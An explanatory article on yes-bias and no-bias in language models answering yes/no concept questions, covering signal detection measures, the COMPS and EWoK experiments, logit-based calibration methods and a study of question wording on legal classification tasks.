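# Yes-bias and acquiescence in language models answering yes/no questions about concepts

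## What a lean toward "yes" is and how it is measured

A binary concept question is a yes/no question that asks whether a concept or property applies to a thing or a text. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) give the example "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" to illustrate the questions they put to sixteen language models. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Bhatt and Ivanova pair the iguana with a trolley, so that the correct answer about the same property is "yes" for the iguana and "no" for the trolley.

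The answers to many yes/no questions about the same thing can be written as a vector, a row of numbers with 1 for each "yes" and 0 for each "no", in which a person can look up what each entry means. *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) gives an example with three questions, which ask whether an article is about AI, about sports and about food. For the text "Apple is a technology company." the answers are yes, no and no, so the vector is [1, 0, 0]. The "yes" is generous, since the sentence mentions technology but not AI. A stricter answerer would have produced [0, 0, 0], and a search for texts about AI would have given a different result.

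Random errors add noise to such a vector, whereas a lean pushes most errors in one direction. A model that leans toward "yes" attributes properties to things that lack them, so the vectors of unrelated things end up sharing false properties. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (2024), which builds such vectors for texts, therefore lists faithful answers to the yes/no questions as a requirement of its method.

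### Many "yes" answers are not yet a bias

Yes-bias is a tendency to answer "yes" more often than the questions warrant, and no-bias is the same tendency toward "no". If a model is asked whether an iguana has a tail, has scales, lays eggs and breathes air, four "yes" answers do not suggest a bias, because the base rate (the share of items whose true answer is "yes") is 100%. The same four answers about a trolley would all be wrong and would suggest a yes-bias. A count of "yes" answers is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

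Models can also lean toward "no". *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean toward "no" on yes/no datasets in all the models it covers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leans toward "yes" in some models and toward "no" in others.

### Acquiescence in surveys

The suspicion that models might favour "yes" comes from research on people. Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for people's tendency to agree with whatever a question asserts. *Survey Research* (Krosnick, 1999) reports that across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion while 42% disagreed with its opposite, although the two answers express the same view. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, and 10% disagreed with both. Krosnick puts the average effect at about 10% and finds comparable evidence for yes/no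 questions, including factual ones, which people answer correctly more often when the correct answer is "yes".

It is less clear why people do this. Some may simply be agreeable, and some may defer to an interviewer of higher status. Krosnick favours a third explanation, in which people look for reasons to agree first and, if they are tired or the question is hard, stop before they reach the reasons to disagree. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest that "yes" may become a default because it is the more common answer in the language people hear. Of these explanations, this one would apply most directly to a model trained on text.

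Questionnaire writers usually guard against acquiescence by reversing some items. For example, a sociability scale will include both "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing", and agreement with the second counts against sociability. A respondent who agrees with everything then scores in the middle of the scale instead of at the top.

### The word and the logit

An experimenter can read a model's answer in two ways. The simpler is to let the model write an answer and record it. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with five models, instructing them to answer just "Yes" or "No". Of 152,788 replies, 99.4% contained only one of those words.

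The alternative is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Bhatt and Ivanova add up the probabilities of the variants of "Yes" that a model's vocabulary lists separately, do the same for "No", and compare the totals. Here, the logit is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no", and a logit above zero counts as "yes". If "yes" has probability 0.30 and "no" 0.20, the logit is log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The remaining 0.50, spread over all other words, doesn't affect the logit.

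The two methods can give quite different yes-bias figures for the same model and questions, so the figures are not interchangeable. Braun ran the models at temperature 1.0, a setting at which the program draws each word at random according to its probabilities. If a model puts 60% on "yes" and 40% on "no" for every question, answers drawn this way will be "yes" about 60% of the time. Taking the more probable answer from the logits gives "yes" every time.

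The logit also shows how strongly the model leans toward an answer. Logits of −0.1 and −5 both count as "no", but −0.1 is much closer to "yes". *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, uses a similar graded score, which can rank the texts even where the model gives nearly all of them the same answer. A model that answers "no" to nearly everything may still give higher logits to the cases where "yes" is correct, in which case it has the knowledge but the cut-off is in the wrong place. Calibration shifts the scores or the cut-off to cancel an estimated lean, and it depends on those cases getting higher logits.

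### Measuring the lean

The most direct measure is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. It runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Bhatt and Ivanova use it on balanced sets, in which half the correct answers are "yes", and note that studies of children's yes-bias use the same measure. Balance is essential because answering every question correctly would give a score of −0.8 on a set where only one in ten correct answers is "yes".

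Even on a balanced set, a model that answers perfectly and one that guesses by coin flip could both score zero on this measure. To tell them apart, we also need the hit rate, H, which is the share of true cases answered "yes", and the false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of false cases answered "yes". The perfect model has H = 1 and F = 0, while the guessing model has 0.5 for both.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, turns these two rates into one number for knowledge and another for lean. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the reasoning. Every question produces some amount of evidence for "yes". True cases produce more on average, but the amounts vary, so the true and false cases form two overlapping bell curves. The answerer says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity,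 written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, counted in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between them. Both follow from the observed rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means the answerer cannot separate true cases from false ones. A negative c is a lean toward "yes", meaning the answerer says "yes" on less evidence than a neutral cut-off would require, and a positive c is a lean toward "no".

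The formulas can also be inverted to predict an answerer's hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) from its sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c). *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form for a memory task, with Φ as the inverse of z: H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

Suppose two answerers both have d′ = 2. The lenient one has c = −0.5, which gives H = Φ(1.5) = 0.93 and F = Φ(−0.5) = 0.31. The strict one has c = +0.5, which gives H = Φ(0.5) = 0.69 and F = Φ(−1.5) = 0.07. On a balanced set of 1,000 questions, the lenient answerer misses 33 true cases and accepts 154 false ones, while the strict answerer misses 154 and accepts 33. Both get 81% right, but the lenient one says "yes" to 62% of the questions and the strict one to 38%. The table adds a neutral answerer with the same sensitivity, and a second set in which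 only 10% of the correct answers are "yes".

| | Lenient (c = −0.5) | Neutral (c = 0) | Strict (c = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| "Yes" answers, balanced set | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| (Yes − no) / questions, balanced set | +0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Correct, balanced set | 81% | 84% | 81% |
| "Yes" answers, 10% base rate | 37% | 23% | 13% |
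| Correct, 10% base rate | 72% | 84% | 91% |

Accuracy on the balanced set does not show whether a model is lenient or strict. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two real models that score 0.65 and 0.64 on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. A remedy for one would make the other worse, because gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even where it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it should not.

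The last two rows of the table matter for concept vectors because most properties are false of most things. In these rows, "yes" is the correct answer to only 10% of the questions, but the neutral answerer says "yes" to 23%, even though its criterion has no lean. This happens because its modest false-alarm rate applies to the 90% of questions whose correct answer is "no". An answerer can therefore say "yes" more often than the base rate without having a negative c. The strict answerer is the most accurate of the three on a set like this, so a lean toward "no" can improve accuracy.

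The simple measure can also mislead when comparing models, because it changes with sensitivity even when the criterion stays the same. With c fixed at −0.5 and a balanced set, the measure is +0.38 at d′ = 0, +0.24 at d′ = 2 and +0.06 at d′ = 4. A more knowledgeable model looks less biased because fewer of its cases fall near the cut-off, where the lean can change the answer. A larger or better-trained model may therefore show a smaller surplus of "yes" answers without any change in its criterion.

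d′ and c have weaknesses of their own. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that d′ is free of the lean only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Plain yes/no answers cannot test this, though graded ones can, which is another reason to record logits. The formulas also break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, as happens with a model that never says "yes" to a false case, because z is then infinite. A common repair adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of true and false cases before dividing. And c does not travel well: as Dong and colleagues stress, a criterion estimated from ordinary right-or-wrong labels is relative to the mix of examples in that benchmark, so a c of −0.5 on one dataset and +0.2 on another need not mean that the model changed its habits.

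### Why one wording is not enough

All of these measures rely on observing that the model answered "yes". Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that such an answer combines the verdict, the word that expresses it and, where the prompt prints the two options, that word's place in the list. A negative c could reflect a readiness to accept what the question claims or a preference for the word "yes" whatever it means. Asking more questions in the same wording will make the estimate of c more precise but will not resolve this ambiguity.

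Reversed items, the remedy used in surveys, don't settle this either, because they cancel both kinds of lean without showing which is present. Someone who agrees both that they enjoy socializing and that they don't may be agreeable, or may just favour the answer "agree". To tell the two apart, researchers need a question that keeps the claim the same but makes "no" the answer that accepts it. Braun's prompts include both "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" An answerer that tends to accept the claim will answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, while one that prefers the word "yes" will answer "yes" to both.

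## Sixteen models asked whether things have a property

Bhatt and Ivanova asked each question in only one wording, so their results cannot separate a readiness to accept a claim from a preference for the word "yes". They did vary the kind of question, the text before it, and the size, family and training of the model. Whether the models leaned toward "yes" or "no" changed with several of these.

### From sentence pairs to questions

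The iguana and trolley questions come from COMPS, an older dataset of paired statements in which only one of each pair is true, such as "An iguana basks in the sun" and "A trolley basks in the sun". The question version, COMPS-YNQ, contains 2,100 questions sampled from a pool of 7,184, and "yes" is correct for half of them.

COMPS has several ways of choosing the thing that lacks the property. Bhatt and Ivanova used the pairs in which it was chosen at random, because these are the easiest for models to tell apart. Answering "no" for a trolley takes little knowledge, whereas an animal that avoids the sun would be a harder test. Easy questions probably understate a bias toward one answer, because few cases fall near the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

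The other dataset, EWoK-YNQ, puts a sentence of context before each question. One context is "Chao is making Yan's job easier", followed by either "Is Chao helping Yan?" or "Is Chao hindering Yan?" In another context, Chao is making the job harder, which reverses both answers. The question alone therefore doesn't determine the answer, and a model has to combine the context with knowledge of helping and hindering. The dataset has 2,056 questions in 11 domains, including social interactions and physical relations.

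The sixteen models come from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. Each family has models of two sizes, and each size has a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The Qwen models, for example, are Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen1.5-14B and their chat versions, with about 7 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All sixteen models were small even by 2025 standards and are now old.

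Every model answered the questions in two settings. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question. The few-shot prompt added a one-line instruction to answer yes/no questions and two worked examples, one answered "yes" and one answered "no".

### The sign changes with the dataset and the prompt

All four families leaned toward "yes" on bare COMPS questions. On bare EWoK questions, MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "no", while Falcon still leaned toward "yes". Adding the instruction and the examples changed MPT's slight lean toward "yes" on COMPS to a lean toward "no", and did the same to Falcon's lean on EWoK.

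These reversals don't look like noise, because all four models in a family leaned the same way for each combination of dataset and prompt. But models in a family share a design and much of their training, so the results are closer to four independent observations than to sixteen.

The examples also reduced the lean in three of the families, but not in MPT. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest that a longer prompt is an extra burden for weak models, and point out that the smaller MPT model has the fewest parameters of its class and the least training text. The difference in parameters is slight (6.7 billion, against 7.3 to 7.7 billion), so the difference in training text (1 trillion tokens, against 1.5 to 4 trillion) seems the more likely explanation. This is tentative, because the evidence comes from only one family.

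Instruction tuning reduced the lean in every condition. On the scale from −1 to +1, the average reduction on COMPS was 0.156 with bare questions and 0.146 with examples. On EWoK it was 0.040 with bare questions and 0.166 with examples. Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the typical spread between models, was 1.31 and 0.84 on COMPS and 0.29 and 0.74 on EWoK, in the same order. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large, so the effect was large on COMPS, moderate on EWoK with examples and small on EWoK without them.

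A model's surplus of "yes" or "no" answers can shrink because its knowledge improves, even if its criterion doesn't move. *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova's follow-up, contains enough figures to check this for one pair of newer models, Llama3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version. On COMPS questions with two examples, the base model got 79.0% right and answered "yes" to 31.5%, while the tuned model got 86.3% right and answered "yes" to 46.4%. On a balanced set, accuracy and the share of "yes" answers together determine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which are 0.605 and 0.025 for the base model and 0.827 and 0.101 for the tuned one.

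These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.2 for both models, while the criterion falls from 0.85 before instruction tuning to 0.17 after it. In this pair, instruction tuning removed most of the lean toward "no" without changing the ability to separate true from false cases, so the seven-point gain in accuracy came from a better-placed criterion.

### What this implies about people

Bhatt and Ivanova use the mixed signs to argue about the source of yes-bias in humans. They compare a social explanation, in which people say "yes" to please others or avoid confrontation, with a distributional one, in which "yes" is a default picked up from language. Language models learn from text without these social motives, so if the distributional explanation were right, they should lean toward "yes" as people do. Because the models don't do so consistently, Bhatt and Ivanova conclude that the human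 bias comes mainly from social factors outside language.

Other studies support the observation that models differ from people. Braun found that models lean toward "no" on English legal texts, and the twelve models in *RBCorr* lean toward "no" on yes/no questions. Bhatt and Ivanova note on their poster that children say "yes" more often to questions they cannot answer. By contrast, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models lean most strongly toward "no" when they lack the relevant knowledge, and that the lean weakens when they are given the missing context or allowed to answer "I don't know."

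The inference from this difference to a social cause is weaker. It depends on "yes" being the more common answer in the models' training text, and Bhatt and Ivanova did not count how often each answer appears there. Children learn from speech addressed to them, and its mix of answers may be very different from the mix in a trillion tokens of written text.

A model learns which words tend to follow which kinds of text, as well as how common each word is overall. This could make it lean toward "yes" after one kind of question and toward "no" after another. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-J to label texts as hateful or neutral, but gave it random words instead of real texts. GPT-J had no preference when the words were random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when they were drawn at random from a collection of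 tweets about hate speech, so vocabulary alone can evidently create a lean. We would expect a model that learns this way to show reversals between COMPS and EWoK, so those reversals rule out only the simplest distributional account, in which "yes" has a fixed advantage everywhere.

There are also explanations besides the social and distributional ones. Krosnick's preferred explanation of acquiescence in surveys is that respondents stop thinking too early. So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that models copy the human bias toward yes from text, but it doesn't explain why humans have that bias.

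### Estimating the lean from an empty input

Because the lean varies so much, a correction has to estimate it first. Most methods then subtract the estimate from every question's logit, so a question counts as "yes" if its logit exceeds the estimate and "no" otherwise. The methods differ in the inputs they use for the estimate.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) began this line of work in *Calibrate Before Use* with GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. They found that GPT-3 favoured labels that appeared often in the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. On a dataset with 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Together, these biases usually just shifted the scores. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 called too many reviews positive at the usual cut-off of 0.50, but a cut-off of 0.68 would have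 made it 94% accurate.

To find the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, so an unbiased model should give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. A review then counts as positive only if "Positive" gets more than 61.8%, which is equivalent to subtracting log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48 from its log-odds. In practice they averaged the probabilities from three empty inputs. Accuracy rose by up to 30 percentage points.

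Bhatt and Ivanova's "generic" correction is a more radical version:

1. Give the model only the special token that marks the beginning of a text, with no question, instruction or examples.
2. Read off the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word.
3. Subtract these two values from the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for every question, and take whichever is now higher.

This targets the advantage a word has from being common in the training text. Unlike the "N/A" method, it can't detect a bias that comes from the prompt, because it leaves out the prompt.

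Even with the prompt in place, an empty input may not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in tasks that compare two texts, such as deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both slots contain "N/A", the texts match, which pushes the model towards answering that one supports the other. The estimate of the model's bias then includes a lean that the real questions don't produce. On one such task, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81% to 57%. It may have the same problem on EWoK questions, which pair a question with a context.

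### Estimating the lean from the questions

Later methods therefore used inputs closer to the real data. Fei and colleagues build their empty inputs from random words in the dataset, which keeps its vocabulary but removes the meaning. They average the model's probabilities over 20 such texts, then divide its probabilities for the real input by that average, as in contextual calibration. Over 24 datasets, this raised GPT-J's average score by 20%, with the largest gains on datasets whose vocabulary had biased the model most.

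Zhou and colleagues drop the empty input altogether. They run the model on a batch of M real, unlabelled questions and take the average score of each answer as the estimate:

mean score of "yes" = (1/M) × Σ log p(Yes | Qᵢ)

and likewise for "no". Subtracting both averages centres the logits on zero. About ten questions were enough for good results in their tests, and average accuracy over 13 tasks rose from 66% to 74% for PaLM 2-S. More recently, *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) has proposed estimates that change from query to query, on the grounds that a single estimate misses variation in the lean and a separate set of test runs for every query costs too much.

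Bhatt and Ivanova's "specific" correction is close to the batch method, but it takes the estimate from a balanced set of training questions. They split each dataset into five parts and use four to estimate the lean in the fifth, then repeat this until every part has had its turn. For COMPS, that means 1,680 questions for the estimate and 420 for the test each time. The correction term is half the average gap between the two answers over the n training questions:

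k = (1/2n) × [Σ log p(Yes | Qᵢ) − Σ log p(No | Qᵢ)]

If "yes" scores higher on average, k is positive. Subtracting k from the "yes" score and adding it to the "no" score lowers every logit by 2k, which is the average logit of the training questions. (The printed paper has the signs the other way round, which would double the lean. The poster has the subtraction right.)

In the poster's example, "Sally pays salary to Harry. Is Sally Harry's boss?", the log-probabilities are −4.675 for "yes" and −5.179 for "no". The logit is the difference, 0.504, so the model correctly answers "yes". Suppose the average logit over the training questions is 0.3. Subtracting it leaves 0.204, and the answer is still "yes". If the average is 0.8, the corrected logit is −0.296, and the answer changes to "no", which is wrong. The correction improves overall accuracy only if it fixes more answers than it spoils.

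Those two log-probabilities correspond to 0.9% for "yes" and 0.6% for "no", with the other 98.5% going to different continuations. The method still extracts an answer by comparing the two, but a model that gives them so little probability is hardly answering a yes/no question, and its preference between them may be a poor predictor of how it would answer when it does.

| Method | Inputs used for the estimate | Labels needed |
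|---|---|---|
| Generic (Bhatt and Ivanova) | Start-of-text token alone | No |
| Contextual (Zhao and colleagues) | Full prompt with "N/A" or similar | No |
| Domain-context (Fei and colleagues) | Full prompt with random words from the dataset | No |
| Batch (Zhou and colleagues) | Real questions, whatever their answers | No |
| Specific (Bhatt and Ivanova) | Real questions, half of them with "yes" as the correct answer | To ensure balance |

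The balance in the last row is essential because an unbiased model's average logit should be near zero only if half the questions deserve a "yes". If most deserve a "no", the average will be negative even without bias, and subtracting it will push the model toward "yes". This is a serious problem when the concepts are rare. The batch method carries the same risk and has no labels that would reveal the problem. The formula for k doesn't use the correct answers, but someone has to know them to assemble a balanced set.

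### How well the two corrections worked

Bhatt and Ivanova report changes in bias and accuracy as percentages of the uncorrected models' values, averaged over all sixteen models. A change in bias of −100% means the bias is gone, and a larger drop means it has reversed. At −150%, for example, a bias of +0.40 would become −0.20. A +5% change in accuracy would raise a model from 70% to 73.5%.

| | Generic: bias | Generic: accuracy | Specific: bias | Specific: accuracy |
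|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPS, bare questions | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| EWoK, bare questions | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| COMPS, two examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| EWoK, two examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

The generic correction overshot in three of the four conditions and removed about half the lean in the fourth. On EWoK with examples, it left an opposite lean slightly larger than the original. It also made the models less accurate in three conditions.

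The reversals between datasets explain much of this failure. The generic correction uses a single number for each model, whatever the questions. But the twelve MPT, Qwen and OLMo models lean toward "yes" on bare COMPS questions and toward "no" on bare EWoK questions. Shifting them toward "no" would help on COMPS and hurt on EWoK, and shifting them toward "yes" would do the opposite, so no single number could have worked for both, however well the researchers had estimated it.

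The specific correction removed between 91% and 106% of the average lean. The leans of individual models also ended up close to zero, so the result isn't just due to positive and negative leans in different models cancelling out. Accuracy rose by 1% to 7%. The correction lowered a model family's accuracy in only one case, MPT on bare COMPS questions.

Signal detection theory would predict gains this small, because removing a bias toward one answer replaces one kind of error with another, and total errors fall only a little unless the bias was extreme.

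*RBCorr* also subtracts average scores over a balanced set, but Bhatt and Ivanova found that 100 questions were enough for a stable estimate. They tested the correction on COMPS, EWoK and two other sets of yes/no questions, one on arithmetic and one, bAbI, on short stories. In an extreme case, Llama3.1-8B answered "yes" to only 9% of the bAbI questions. Its accuracy was 59.0%, which implies that practically all of its "yes" answers were correct and that it wrongly answered "no" to 82% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes". The correction raised its accuracy to 87.9%.

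| Accuracy with two examples | Llama3.1-8B: before | After | Instruction-tuned: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.6% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| bAbI | 59.0% | 87.9% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| COMPS | 79.0% | 87.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| EWoK | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 75.5% |

Before the correction, the tuned model scored higher than the base model on all four datasets, by 28 points on bAbI. Afterwards, the base model was slightly ahead on two and at most 3 points behind on the other two. Anyone comparing the uncorrected scores would have concluded that the base model knew much less.

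The same experiments suggest that the generic correction failed because it left out the rest of the prompt, and that an empty input can be quite informative about the lean when the rest is kept. Contextual calibration, which keeps the instruction and the examples and empties only the question, raised the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B by 7 to 12 points on these four datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that models tend to repeat the latest label. The examples in these prompts end with a "yes", so that tendency should have produced a lean toward "yes". The models leaned toward "no", so the order of the examples cannot be the reason.

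### Whether a cut-off carries over to new questions

In both papers, the correction worked on questions that were not used to estimate it. But these questions closely resembled the training questions. They came from the same dataset and used the same prompt, and a random split can easily put the iguana question in one part and the trolley question in the other. Someone who wants to ask about new properties needs to know whether the cut-off still works after a larger change.

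A bias correction estimated in one situation usually does not transfer to another. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova tested transfers that changed only the dataset, only the model or only the prompt. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy that a fresh estimate would have achieved. By this standard, 22% of 912 transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10% of transfers between models and between prompts. The standard is demanding, but the average results were also poor. On average, transfers between datasets gained 1.3 points of accuracy, while transfers between models or prompts gained nothing and slightly increased the bias. These figures include multiple-choice and three-way questions as well as yes/no ones.

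A cut-off can fail to transfer even when the underlying scores are excellent. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two models to detect whether a text contained the answer to a question. Like scores based on the words "yes" and "no", these classifiers' scores need a cut-off. The researchers trained the classifiers to tell texts with the answer from bare background texts, then tested them on new scenarios in which some texts had an irrelevant sentence added.

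Within each new scenario, the classifiers almost always ranked the texts with the answer above the texts with the irrelevant sentence. But with the cut-off from training, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on true cases and on false cases) was only 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.59 for Gemma-2-9B, where guessing would give 0.50. When Zhang and colleagues chose a new cut-off on half of the new scenarios and tested it on the other half, the figures rose to 0.90 and 0.92. A modest number of labelled cases from the new scenarios was therefore enough to recover most of the information already in the classifiers' scores.

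Fresh calibration does not always work either. *TriCalRAG* (2026) tested two models on the yes/no question of whether a five-line excerpt from a computer log shows an anomaly, which half the excerpts do. It used four sources of logs and three kinds of prompt, giving 24 combinations. In 11 of them, the model gave the same answer to more than 85% of the excerpts. Contextual calibration reduced this number to 10, and batch calibration increased it to 12. Showing the model three similar excerpts with their correct labels did help. Before calibration, none of the eight combinations with these examples was this one-sided, compared with five of the eight with no examples.

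Subtracting the average can still leave answers very one-sided, because it produces an even split only if the scores are spread evenly around their average. A few extremely low scores can lower the average so much that nearly all the others are above it. If anomalies don't receive higher scores than normal excerpts, an even split would be no more accurate than a lopsided one.

### Newer models

The sixteen models in the original experiment are far behind current ones, so the size of their bias is mostly of historical interest, but newer models still show the tendency. *RBCorr* covers models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the bias in the largest is usually smaller but still present. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* covers 29 models, including GPT-5.4-mini. It measures each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes"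 and questions whose correct answer is "no", and uses the lower of the two as the score, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance.

*TriCalRAG* also found that the direction of the bias depends on the dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.1-70B both reported too many anomalies in the same two of the four log sources and too few in the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "yes" to 92% of the excerpts from one source and 11% of those from another. Its overall rate was 52%, almost exactly the correct figure, so a check that pooled the four sources would have missed the bias. Each model ran only once, but the two come from different companies, so their agreement suggests that the direction depends more on the logs than on the model.

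The corrections can't be used on many commercial models because they require log-probabilities, which the provider may not disclose. As a less precise alternative, Bhatt and Ivanova suggest asking the same question many times at a high temperature and estimating the probabilities from the answers.

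## One classification question in five wordings

Braun kept the texts and the tasks fixed and changed only the wording of the question. The experiment follows up *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja et al., 2024), which put 2,578 pairs of survey questions to nine models. Those models were sensitive to changes in wording, but they generally didn't shift their answers the way people do, and they showed no consistent acquiescence.

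Braun had doubts about this result because only 176 of the questions concerned acquiescence, and because the researchers had turned them into yes/no questions by adding phrases such as "don't you agree" or "wouldn't you say". It isn't always clear whether "yes" expresses agreement with such phrases, so Braun wanted wordings without the negation.

### Five ways to ask about a clause

Braun's nine tasks all use legal texts, about 7,600 in total. Seven tasks are in English, one is in German and one in Polish. Some need little legal knowledge: the largest English task asks whether a sentence defines a term. Others ask whether a clause caps a party's liability or forbids it to compete, and the German and Polish tasks ask whether a clause is void or unfair. Five models answered every question in five wordings, which Braun illustrates with a contract clause:

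| Wording | Question | Answer that means "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "What kind of clause is this?" (options "Valid" and "Void") | "Valid" |
| Plain | "Is this clause valid?" | "Yes" |
| Agree | "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" | "Yes" |
| Negated | "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" | Unclear |
| Disagree | "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" | "No" |

Below, A is the option listed first in the neutral wording, here "Valid", and B is the other. An acquiescent model would choose A more often in the "agree" and "disagree" wordings than when offered both options.

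For the 3,394 English texts, the models gave these answers:

| Model | A, neutral | "Yes", plain | "Yes", agree | "Yes", negated | "Yes", disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,003 | 2,279 | 2,532 | 2,004 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,306 | 1,416 | 1,680 | 2,660 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,398 | 2,557 | 2,703 | 1,789 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,263 | 1,289 | 1,419 | 3,125 |
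| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,249 | 1,417 | 1,604 | 1,918 |

Braun compared the number of "no" answers to each yes/no wording with the number of B answers to the neutral question. For the plain question, every model gave more "no" answers than B answers, by between 31% and 203%. The increase was a little smaller for "agree" (29% to 187%) and smaller again for "don't you agree" (21% to 148%). For "disagree", where "no" means A, four of the five models still gave more "no" answers than B answers.

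Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no" regardless of its meaning, rather than toward disagreeing. This applies only to English. In German and Polish the wording also changed many answers, but not in the same direction for every model. The plain German question, for example, raised Mistral's count by 220% and lowered GPT-4o's by 24%.

### A baseline with a lean of its own

This conclusion depends on the neutral wording being unbiased. In the answer key in Braun's appendix, A is correct for 1,679 of the English texts, or 49.5%, but the models chose A for between 52% and 88% of the English texts. They therefore gave too few B answers to begin with, and any wording that brought them closer to the correct share would look like a lean toward "no".

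The task on soliciting customers shows this most clearly. Half of its 84 clauses restrict a party from soliciting the other party's customers. The neutral and plain wordings use the same question, word for word, but the neutral one permits the answers "Restricted" and "Unrestricted" and the plain one permits "Yes" and "No". (The instructions before the question are also the same in both, though they describe liability caps, apparently by mistake.) With the first pair of answers, all five models called every clause restricted. With "Yes" and "No", they said "no" to between 39 and 47 clauses and got at least 94% right. The number of "no" answers rose from zero because the models answered more clauses correctly.

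Across all the English tasks, Braun's figures imply that the plain wording raised accuracy from 61% to 73% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 58% to 80% for Mistral, from 59% to 74% for Gemma and from 68% to 81% for GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 84% to 82%. It was the only model whose neutral answers were split about evenly between A and B, so it had no lean toward either letter to correct.

It is unclear why the models tended to choose A. The neutral prompt always named A first, but A was usually also the more specific label, such as "Definition" as opposed to "Other".

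The comparison for "disagree" has a further problem, because it compares "no" answers, which mean A, with a count of B answers. Compared with the A answers instead, "no" was less frequent in all five models. Gemma, for example, chose A 2,985 times in the neutral wording but said "no" to the "disagree" question only 1,605 times. So all the models moved away from A in both wordings, by saying "yes" to the "disagree" question and "no" to the other. We would expect this if the neutral wording had inflated the number of A answers.

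### The same answers without the baseline

The "agree" and "disagree" questions can be compared without a baseline. A consistent answerer says "yes" to exactly one of them, so the two shares of "yes" should average 50%. This holds whatever the correct answers are, even for someone who accepts every claim. An average above 50% suggests a preference for the word "yes", and one below 50% suggests a preference for "no".

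The same answers also give a measure of acquiescence, which is the share that accept the claim, by "yes" to "agree" or "no" to "disagree". In English, an unbiased model should be near 49.5%. The following figures are a calculation from Braun's counts and do not appear in the paper:

| Model | Average "yes", English | Average "yes", German | Average "yes", Polish | Claim accepted, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
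| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 48% | 64% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60% | 43% | 58% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64% | 58% | 53% | 61% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 81% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% | 43% |

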